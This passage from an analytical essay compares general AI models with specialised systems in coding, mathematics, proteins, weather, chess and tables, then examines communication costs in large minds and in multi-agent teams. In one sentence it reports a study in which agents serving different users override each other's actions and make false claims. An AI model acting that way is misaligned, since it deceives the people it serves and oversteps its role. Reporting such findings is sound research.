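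A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithmic division. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reports that in the other division, which sets an open-ended task, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat a custom OpenAI model by about 9.5%. These matches show how fast AI is improving relative to people. They are evidence about generality only to the extent that we know how much OpenAI tuned each system for contests.

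Nvidia researchers published a more informative comparison in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). They further trained two general models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Ultra, on contest problems, using solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model. They then trained Nano on 2,847 problems, rewarding it only when its program passed every test.

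The table gives average results for a single attempt at each problem from two 2025 contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils and the ICPC finals for university teams. Active parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each piece of text.

| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano (3 billion active parameters) | General | 21.7% | 16.9% |
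| Nemotron Nano, tuned | Specialist | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra (55 billion active parameters) | General | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra, tuned | Specialist | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% | 65.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Tuning made the small model roughly as good at contest programming as an untuned one with 18 times as many active parameters. But the best general models still beat both specialised models. When the researchers retrained Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2, its IOI score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. They tested the tuned models only on programming, so the results don't show how tuning affected their performance in other fields.

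In August 2026 the team ran a tuned Ultra on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, as an unofficial entrant with the same time and submission limits as the student contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

The system used up to 760 high-end chips. For each problem it wrote 200 candidate programs, submitted ten, and used the scores to write better ones. After four such rounds it wrote another 1,000 candidates and submitted a final ten. To finish all this during the contest, the team stored the model's parameters less precisely. This lowered the model's single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as much text per second.

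Most of the score probably came from this search rather than the tuning. On the 2025 problems, tuning added about 31 points to Ultra's single-attempt score, and five rounds of search and feedback added another 198. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues had already reached the gold-medal level on those problems by using a similar scheme with a general model, gpt-oss-120b (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). To measure how much the tuning mattered in 2026, someone would have to run GLM-5.2 through the same five rounds on the same chips.

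A specialist's lead can be brief, as an earlier comparison shows. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The general model o1 was rated 1,673 on the contest site CodeForces. OpenAI then built a specialist, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed method for choosing which programs to submit. The extra training raised the rating to 1,807, and the full selection method raised it to 2,214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the hand-designed method.

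The gap was similar on the six problems of IOI 2024. The specialist scored 213 points after writing 10,000 candidates for each part of each problem, grouping those that gave the same outputs, and ranking the groups. In a later test, o3 wrote about 1,000 candidates per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. The model scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's outputs with those of its faster solution.

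o3 was a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning, so this comparison was not at equal resources. OpenAI got better results by specialising a given model, but its next general model brought a larger improvement. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts this pattern as long as computation keeps getting cheaper. Specialising o3 might have put a specialised model ahead again.

### Mathematics

The best-known AI result of late 2026 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's general language model, and announced it on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians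 ran several checkers on it and confirmed the day after the announcement that the steps were valid. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered Claude's search, first in a simple setting and then in another where combining two ideas seemed possible. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial. Checking the proof required Lean, a highly specialised proof checker, because nobody could check 17 million lines by hand. The result is therefore strong evidence of what a general reasoner can do with specialised tools, but weaker evidence of what it can do without them.

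In the summer, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. An early version of Astra, a general model, produced the solutions for less than $2,000 each at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so the average cost of a solution could be much higher.

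Dedicated provers have also produced research, though not on problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean and searches for a proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 five leading journals had accepted articles that people wrote based on AxiomProver's proofs. Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems on the December 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard test for university students, eight of them within the exam time.

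The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for school pupils, gives a longer record. In 2024 Google reached silver-medal level with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two systems built for mathematics, which solved four problems after two to three days of computation. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold-medal level within the 4.5-hour time limit. OpenAI also reached gold that year, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports the company's statement that its model was not specific to the olympiad. According to an AFP report in Himalaya Times (2025), the organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI companies had used or whether people had helped.

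By July 2026 the contest had become too easy to separate the best systems. Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their models, the first by any AI, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and to Axiom's dedicated system. All four scored 42 out of 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), so the results don't show whether the dedicated system or the general ones were better.

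The prices still differ a great deal. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a test by Cline, a maker of coding tools, that took each model's best result from several runs and used an AI judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30, nearly twice the human median of 16, for 12 cents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only 35 in Cline's test, compared with 42 in Das's, so results depend on the set-up as well as the model. All of these are general models, so a buyer who wants cheap mathematics can choose a smaller general model instead of a specialist.

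Harder tests leave more room to compare systems. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier in mid-2026, while an earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of the year. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of ten research problems in a test called First Proof. Researchers could compare a dedicated prover with a general model that has access to Lean by giving both the same budget per problem on the next such set.

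### Protein structure and hurricanes

At a blind prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, about two-thirds of the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain the design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions along the chain tend to mutate together, they are often close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold combines this evidence with known structures to predict the position of each atom.

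AlphaFold needed little computation by current standards. Jumper and colleagues trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which is less than 10²² FLOP even at the chips' full speed. Training GPT-6 Astra took around 100,000 times as much. If a general model predicts protein structures less well, the main reason is therefore its training data, not the need to spread a similar amount of computation over too many fields. Its developers trained it on text, images and code rather than on the alignments and atomic coordinates that AlphaFold learned from.

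A more general training method has come close to AlphaFold's accuracy but hasn't matched it. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained a model with up to 15 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as language models learn to fill in text. ESMFold, a version that also predicts structures, doesn't need to search for related proteins, so it can be many times faster than AlphaFold. On the proteins from the 2020 contest, it scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold. The system with the broader method was faster and the more specialised one was more accurate, the reverse of the result in programming.

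Because AlphaFold's code is public, a general model that can run programs can get AlphaFold's prediction and use it to plan an experiment or explain a disease. This is the inclusion argument in practice, since the general model relies entirely on AlphaFold for the structure but adds abilities that AlphaFold lacks.

In hurricane forecasting, too, the strongest AI system is specialised. Google DeepMind trained its model on decades of global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Up to 6 September in the 2026 season, it predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well. Michael Lowry gives these figures in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The official forecasters can consult DeepMind's model as well as others, so on storm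 paths it outperformed experts who had access to it. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) adds that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The systems that DeepMind's model overtook were narrower in one respect. Forecasters traditionally used global simulations to predict a storm's path and finer regional simulations to predict its strength, because a global simulation at high resolution takes too much computation. DeepMind's model predicts both. This breadth within weather forecasting helped, although the model still can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. A general language model can turn the forecast into evacuation advice, but to make its own forecast it would need the current state of the atmosphere, which consists of millions of numbers on a grid.

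### Chess and tables of data

In chess, general models have had much further to go. The leading engine, Stockfish, has a rating of around 3,600 on lists of games between engines. When Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for general language models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won without the help of an engine. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, put its level at about 1,200. Under the usual rating formula, a player 2,400 points weaker can expect to score

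1 / (1 + 10^(2,400/400)) ≈ 0.000001

points per game, or about one point in a million games. The ratings come from different pools, and general models have improved a great deal since then, so the present gap may be much smaller.

The weakness probably comes from the training, not the type of network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the architecture of most language models, on about 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. The model has only 270 million parameters and doesn't search through possible moves, but it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. A general model could presumably learn to do the same if its developers included such data, but they have little reason to pay for this when anyone can download a stronger engine for free. An agent that can run programs can also download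 Stockfish and use it to play equally well.

Results are mixed on tables of data, such as a bank's records of customers and loans. The usual specialist method combines many decision trees, each of which sorts rows by a series of simple questions. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that such methods still beat neural networks on tables with around 10,000 rows, and were also faster.

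TabPFN, a neural network for tables, has since overtaken tree-based methods on small tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* how they trained it on millions of artificial tables so that it could make predictions from a new table without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than the strongest earlier methods, which were fitted separately to each table, did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN specialises in one data format, but the tables can cover a very broad range of subjects, including loans, tumours and wine.

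General language models have an advantage when labelled examples are scarce, because they can use the meaning of the column headings. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) turned each row into a short text and asked a language model for a prediction. This was competitive with decision trees when there were only a few examples, but the advantage shrank as examples accumulated. With a large table, a general model will usually do better by writing a program that trains decision trees than by making the predictions itself. A bank that scores a million loans a day would also save money by running that program without the language model, which would cost $10,000 a day at even one cent per loan.

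### What breadth costs

The models compared so far differ in data, compute and date as well as in breadth. Some researchers have isolated breadth by training models that differ mainly in how many languages they cover. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, kept model size fixed and raised the number of languages from 7 to 100. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Results for languages with little text of their own improved at first as others were added, then worsened as more languages shared the same model capacity. A larger model reduced the loss.

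*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) tested when this happens by training more than 10,000 small models. For a language with little data, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. It helped most when the added languages had similar grammar. For languages with plenty of data, multilingual training consistently made performance worse. Whether transfer helps or hurts overall therefore depends on how much data a task has and on the model's capacity.

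In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to measure how much larger a model must be to avoid the loss. To cover twice as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much data in total. Each language needs only 83% as much data as before, because training on one language also improves the model's performance in others.

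These numbers allow a rough estimate of r(k) for languages. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so each doubling of languages multiplies it by 1.18 × 1.66, or 1.96. If the rule held all the way from one language to 128, which is seven doublings, then:

- the shared model would be 1.18⁷, or about 3.2, times as large as a model for one language
- it would take 1.96⁷, or about 111, times as much training compute
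- 128 separate models would take 128 times as much.

So r(128) would be about 111, and sharing would save only about 13% of the training compute. Each query would also cost about three times as much, unless the model activated only some of its parameters. In Millidge's terms, the cost per task rises by 18% for each doubling of breadth, which is between the two slopes considered earlier (1% and 50%). After ten doublings, it would be about five times as high. Many users would pay five times as much for convenience when a query costs a fraction of a cent, but not when they need billions of queries.

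This estimate favours specialists more than the success of general models might suggest. But each separate model can handle only one language, and the estimate assumes enough data to train them all. Most of the world's languages don't have enough, so a shared model may be the only good option for them. Languages also may not represent other fields well. Mathematics and programming might share more with each other than two languages do, while protein structures and poetry probably share less.

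Training on two types of data can also hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on pairs of data types such as speech and text. In small models the two types competed, and performance on each was worse than in a model trained on that type alone. The researchers used these runs to predict how large a model would have to be for the benefits of combining the types to outweigh the competition. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it outperformed the corresponding single-type models, as predicted. Tests on small models might therefore exaggerate how much breadth reduces performance at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

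In theory, sharing should bring some benefit. Dhar and colleagues extend a standard result in learning theory that limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. If a model learns from n tasks instead of one, with the same number of examples for each, this limit shrinks by a factor of about √n, so with 16 tasks it would be about a quarter as large. However, the theorem limits only the gap between the two errors, not their size. In the earlier model with one shared parameter and two conflicting tasks, the error on each task is 1 however much data there is. Adding tasks makes the estimate of that error more reliable but doesn't reduce the error.

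### Where specialists keep their lead

Specialised models do not always win where a computer can generate unlimited practice. They do in chess, but general models lead in programming and in mathematics in Lean, where practice is also unlimited because a computer can check programs and proofs automatically.

| Field | Leader in late 2026 | Typical input | Feedback for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | General models | Text and code | Automatic tests |
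| Mathematics | General models | Text and formal proofs | Proof checkers |
| Chess | Specialists | Board positions | Games against itself |
| Protein structure | Specialists | Sequences and atomic positions | Laboratory measurements |
| Hurricanes | Specialists | Weather data on a grid | Past storms |
| Tables of data | Specialists, except with few examples | Rows of numbers | Rows with known answers |

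An explanation based on the format of the data fits the results better. General models lead when both the problem and the solution are in language or code, which make up much of their training data, while specialised models lead when the input is a grid, a set of coordinates or a table. Commercial incentives probably reinforce this pattern. Programming is valuable to AI companies and their customers, so developers train general models on it intensively. As Goldfeder and colleagues might point out, the leading general models have in this sense partly specialised in programming and mathematics.

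Users who repeat a task constantly may also keep a specialised model because it costs less per query, even if a general model becomes better at the task. A chess engine runs on a phone, and a bank can score loans with decision trees for almost nothing. Similarly, tuning Nemotron Nano produced a competitive programming model with a fraction of the active parameters of larger models.

### The missing test

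None of the comparisons of programming, mathematics, proteins, weather or chess gives both sides the same compute and data. OpenAI's o3 was newer than its rival, AlphaFold learned from data that general models mostly did not, and the prices of olympiad answers leave out the cost of training. A fair test would have to measure r(k) across unrelated fields in much the way that Longpre and colleagues measured the cost of adding languages:

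1. Choose ten fields, including some that don't use language, such as protein structure and weather.
2. Train one specialist in each field with 10²¹ FLOP, using the best design for that field.
3. Train general models on the data from all ten fields with 1, 2, 4 and 10 times that budget.
4. Find the smallest budget at which a general model matches all ten specialists.
5. Compare the compute each system needs per query, first without tools and then with the same tools for both sides.

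If the general model needed close to ten times a specialist's budget, combining the fields would save almost nothing in training. If it needed about 3.7 times as much, the fields would have 70% of their training in common, as in the earlier example. If it needed more than ten times as much, negative transfer would outweigh the benefit of everything the fields shared.

Together, these runs would use about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The researchers would need to repeat the test at several scales, because competition between tasks seems to affect larger models less. Even a version with 100 times as much compute for every system would use only about 0.3% as much as Astra's training run.

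## Whether communication costs favour one mind or many parts

A general system that matches ten specialists on a test still has to move information between its parts, and a network of specialists has to move it between separate systems. Signals take time to travel, wires take up room, and messages between AI systems use computation that could have gone into solving the problem. All three limit both how large a tightly connected mind can grow and how many separate systems can usefully work together.

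### How far a signal can travel in one step

A one-gigahertz processor takes a billion steps a second, or one every nanosecond. Light, the fastest possible signal, travels about 30 centimetres in that time.

| Distance | Time for light to cross | Steps of a one-gigahertz processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds | 0.33 |
| 1 kilometre, about the size of a data-centre site | 3.3 microseconds | 3,300 |
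| 12,742 kilometres, the Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | 43 million |

A processor that requested a number from the far side of the Earth would wait at least 85 million steps for the reply.

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

S is the number of steps each part can take while a signal crosses the whole system. If S is about 1 or less, all the parts can stay synchronised. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. For the microprocessors of 1999, S was between 0.001 and 0.01. For a one-gigahertz computer as wide as the Earth, it would be 43 million.

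A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind running as software at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before communication delays slowed it down. If the same mind ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within 30 metres. The faster a mind runs, the smaller it must be if all its parts have to keep up with each other.

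Heat makes it harder to keep a fast computer small. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates the largest sphere that could cool itself from its surface alone at 3,600 kelvins, hot enough to melt almost any material. If the sphere gave off as much heat per litre as a brain, its radius could be about 2 kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a generous figure for an ordinary processor, the limit would be 29 centimetres. Running components at 3% of their normal speed can cut their heat to about a thousandth, which allows a radius a thousand times as large. Pumped coolant would also help, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen communication delays.

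Sandberg's solution is to divide a large mind into levels. In people, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary, yet the conscious mind still feels like a single thing that acts immediately. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more levels without losing its unity. Nobody has tested this. A mind whose top level received signals from its parts only once every 43 million steps might resemble an organisation more than a person.

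### Wiring in a planet-sized computer

Connections cause delay and also take up space. Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, named Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processors take a trillionth of a second per step and are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in that time. Each processor has 99 links to nearby processors and only one to a distant processor, yet the long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Zeus would be a ball of wiring covered by a layer of processors 1,350 metres thick, and a signal would take about 60 billion steps to cross Zeus.

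The wiring dominates because its volume grows faster than that of the processors. The number of processors increases with the cube of the radius. If each keeps its one long link, the number of long links increases at the same rate, but their average length also increases with the radius, so the volume of wiring increases with the fourth power. On Sandberg's figures, wiring and processors would take up equal space in a machine with a radius of about 4 kilometres. To keep the proportions constant beyond that, a designer would have to halve the share of long links every time the radius doubled, and the machine would gradually turn into clusters with few connections between them.

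### Why large brains have more modules

Animal brains show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons (the fibres that connect neurons) carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%.

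Suppose a brain became twice as wide and its signals still had to cross it in the same time. They would have to travel twice as fast, so the long axons would have to be four times as wide. Each would have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, or 32 times the volume, in a brain with only eight times the volume. In species with larger brains, delays are longer, neurons are less well connected, and wiring takes up a larger share of the space. Communication already uses about 80% of the energy in the human cortex.

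Larger brains also have more distinct areas with specialised functions. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this mainly saves wiring, though biologists long took it as a sign of intelligence. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, and its neurons could not be as well connected as the mouse's. Neurons with similar functions therefore form tightly connected modules, with few long links between them. If Changizi is right, specialised areas are only weak evidence that specialists think better, because they might be a way to build a generalist with less wiring.

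The remaining long links seem to matter a great deal. In a small study of 29 people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly had the best working memory. Another study found that people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs. These are only correlations. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, quoted in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

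Simulations can test whether pressure to limit wiring is enough alone to produce modules. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small neural networks to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an eight-pixel image, with four pixels on each side. In some runs, only accuracy determined which networks reproduced. In others, having fewer connections also helped. After 25,000 generations, the networks also selected for fewer connections were much more modular. Separate modules for the left and right sides evolved in more than half of those runs, but never when selection was for accuracy alone. The modular networks were also slightly more accurate, and they adapted faster when the researchers changed the task.

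The experiment supports Changizi's explanation, but the task favoured modules because it consisted of two separate questions and a simple way to combine the answers. Penalising connections would not help a network develop modules for a problem that cannot be divided in this way.

### Mixture of experts

Developers of language models also save resources by leaving most of a model idle. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a mixture of experts with about 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and a small router sends each token to eight of them.

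A model needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, so Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 6 billion. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need 60 billion. More parameters let a model store more knowledge, and a mixture of experts lets developers add them without a matching increase in computation. It doesn't save memory, because the computer must keep every expert in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about 60 gigabytes. In larger models the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must send tokens to each other, and this communication offsets some of the saving in arithmetic.

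Whether such a model is one generalist or many specialists depends partly on what the experts specialise in. Developers train the experts together and, unlike human specialists, none can do a task alone. Neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts, and choosing eight out of 128 gives each layer about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the French company Mistral AI found no obvious link between a text's subject and the experts in its own model that processed it.

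It therefore makes most sense to count the whole model as a general reasoner with sparse internal connections. Goldfeder and colleagues could still place it under their exception for broad systems that recover specialisation internally. Either way, the design reduces one disadvantage of breadth, which is that a larger model needs more computation per query. But a specialist can also be a mixture of experts, so a fair comparison would allow both to use the design.

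### Single agents against teams

The parts of one model exchange long lists of numbers, whereas language-model agents usually exchange text, which carries much less information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams are worth this loss. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and single agents got more rounds of work to make up for the teams' working in parallel. Teams took one of four forms: agents that worked independently before a program joined their answers, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two.

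| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give changes relative to the single agent, so the best type of team succeeded 63.1% of the time in financial analysis. In that task, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each action changes what the player can do next. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone and craft the wall. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone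 could already see.

On average across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain because they come from only 20 problems each.

Teams also used more tokens. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator, and five times as many as a hybrid team. Single agents and teams with a coordinator had almost the same overall success rate, so those teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues matched the budget for reasoning, but apparently not the total number of tokens used for communication.

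Extra computation can make teams look better than they are. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examines nine studies to separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of making more attempts. In 14 comparisons from one of these studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%, but a simple vote between five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote also used less computation, because the debaters started by writing the same five answers and then went on to debate them.

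Debate gets expensive quickly as a team grows, because every agent reads what every other agent wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that they use as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If r is a half, two rounds between five agents cost as much as 20 attempts, and two rounds between ten agents cost as much as 65. The problem resembles the wiring in Zeus, since the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts.

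*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams with equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that required linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best type of team averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the difference almost disappeared (42.6% against 42.3%). Teams did better with 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

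Tran and Kiela explain the single agents' lead with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a message an agent writes from its notes can't contain more information about the answer than the notes do. If one agent can read and use all the notes, dividing the work can only lose information. But language models don't use long or messy material perfectly. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the material with random ones, a team that worked in stages did better than a single agent.

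The inequality also does not account for how much work it takes to extract an answer, which matters more on long projects. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, gave agents a finished program that they could run but not read, and asked them to write a program that behaved the same way. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Teams benefited most from having several agents explore the original program before a lead agent wrote the code. This worked as well as dividing every stage of the project among agents, at half the cost. Using more than four agents to write code improved results little further, because they split the code into more files that the lead agent had to fit together.

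Samway and colleagues did not give the single agent the same budget as the team, so it might have done as well with several times as many attempts. The best way to divide the work also depends on the task. On another benchmark, which supplied an outline of the program, extra programmers helped more than extra planners.

The best size for a team of agents may be quite small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens per agent on software projects fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the software, so this doesn't show that teams of eight do the best work.

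### Teams of copies and teams of specialists

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. The copies can work in parallel, read more material than fits into one agent's memory, and catch each other's mistakes, but they all start with the same knowledge.

Tran and Kiela's argument doesn't apply when a true specialist can contribute something that the single agent lacks. Suppose each of three agents sees the result of one coin toss, and they must say whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or two who pool their results, can only guess. All three can answer with certainty after exchanging three bits. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses this kind of example to show that private knowledge can be useless until a team combines all of it.

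Evidence about teams of true specialists is scarce. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined up to 23 language models on hard science questions, and adding models nearly always made the results worse. The pool included models specially trained for physics and chemistry, but a general model built on the same base did better than them even in those subjects. The study therefore shows little about what a team of strong specialists could do.

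Models without special training can still suit different roles. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, had one general model plan a task and another carry it out. They compared each pair with an equally expensive mixture of teams that each used only one of the two models. On software engineering, the best pair scored 44 points higher than the mixture and the worst scored 36 points lower. When the models in the best pair swapped roles, they scored 8 points lower than the mixture.

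A team can do worse than its own expert if the other members don't defer to that expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert, even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. A general model that calls AlphaFold avoids this problem if it uses the predicted structure without averaging it with its own guess.

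Agents with different goals can also work against each other. *Worse Together* (2026) describes 77 scenarios in which several users share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. A single agent that served everyone got better results for the group than a team in which each agent served one user. The agents in the team stalled, overrode each other's actions and made false claims. This is a problem for networks that rely on trade, including some versions of Drexler's services model, although human markets have courts and contracts that these agents lacked.

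### Which tasks favour unity and which favour division

Dividing a task works best when each part can do a lot of work for every message it sends. An agent might read a thousand pages and report one relevant paragraph, or run an experiment for a week and send back one number. A general model that uses AlphaFold needs only the predicted protein structure. A single mind does better when each step depends on details of the previous steps that are hard to summarise, as in planning a sequence of moves or revising an argument.

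Many tasks contain both kinds of work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, in which some machines wait for slower ones or make conflicting changes. A standard formula for such networks, Amdahl's law, gives the greatest possible increase in speed from n workers when a share p of the work can be divided:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

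If 90% of a job can be divided, ten agents can finish it at most 5.3 times as fast as one. If only half can be divided, the limit is 1.8 times. Both figures leave out the time the agents spend on messages.

How often the parts need to communicate also determines whether distance matters. If two processors on opposite sides of the Earth have to exchange a signal after every step, the delay slows them by a factor of about 43 million. The same delay takes up only about 0.001% of the time of two agents who work for an hour between messages. The speed of light therefore rules out a planet-sized mind that is both fast and tightly connected, but it would hardly slow an intelligence explosion driven by millions of separate AI researchers. Those researchers would lose more time to duplicated work and combining their results than to signal delay.

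### An experiment to separate teamwork from specialisation

A team of specialists might beat a single general model because its members communicate, because they know more about their fields, or simply because the team uses more computation. To find out, researchers could train four specialists, in law, chemistry, programming and statistics, and one general model with as much training compute as all four together. The models should have the same number of active parameters, so that a token costs the same from each. The researchers would then compare four arrangements with the same total number of tokens, including messages:

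| Arrangement | Communication | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| The general model makes one long attempt | None | 50 |
| The general model makes several attempts, and a vote or automatic test picks the answer | None | 58 |
| Copies of the general model work as a team | Yes | 56 |
| The four specialists work as a team | Yes | 67 |

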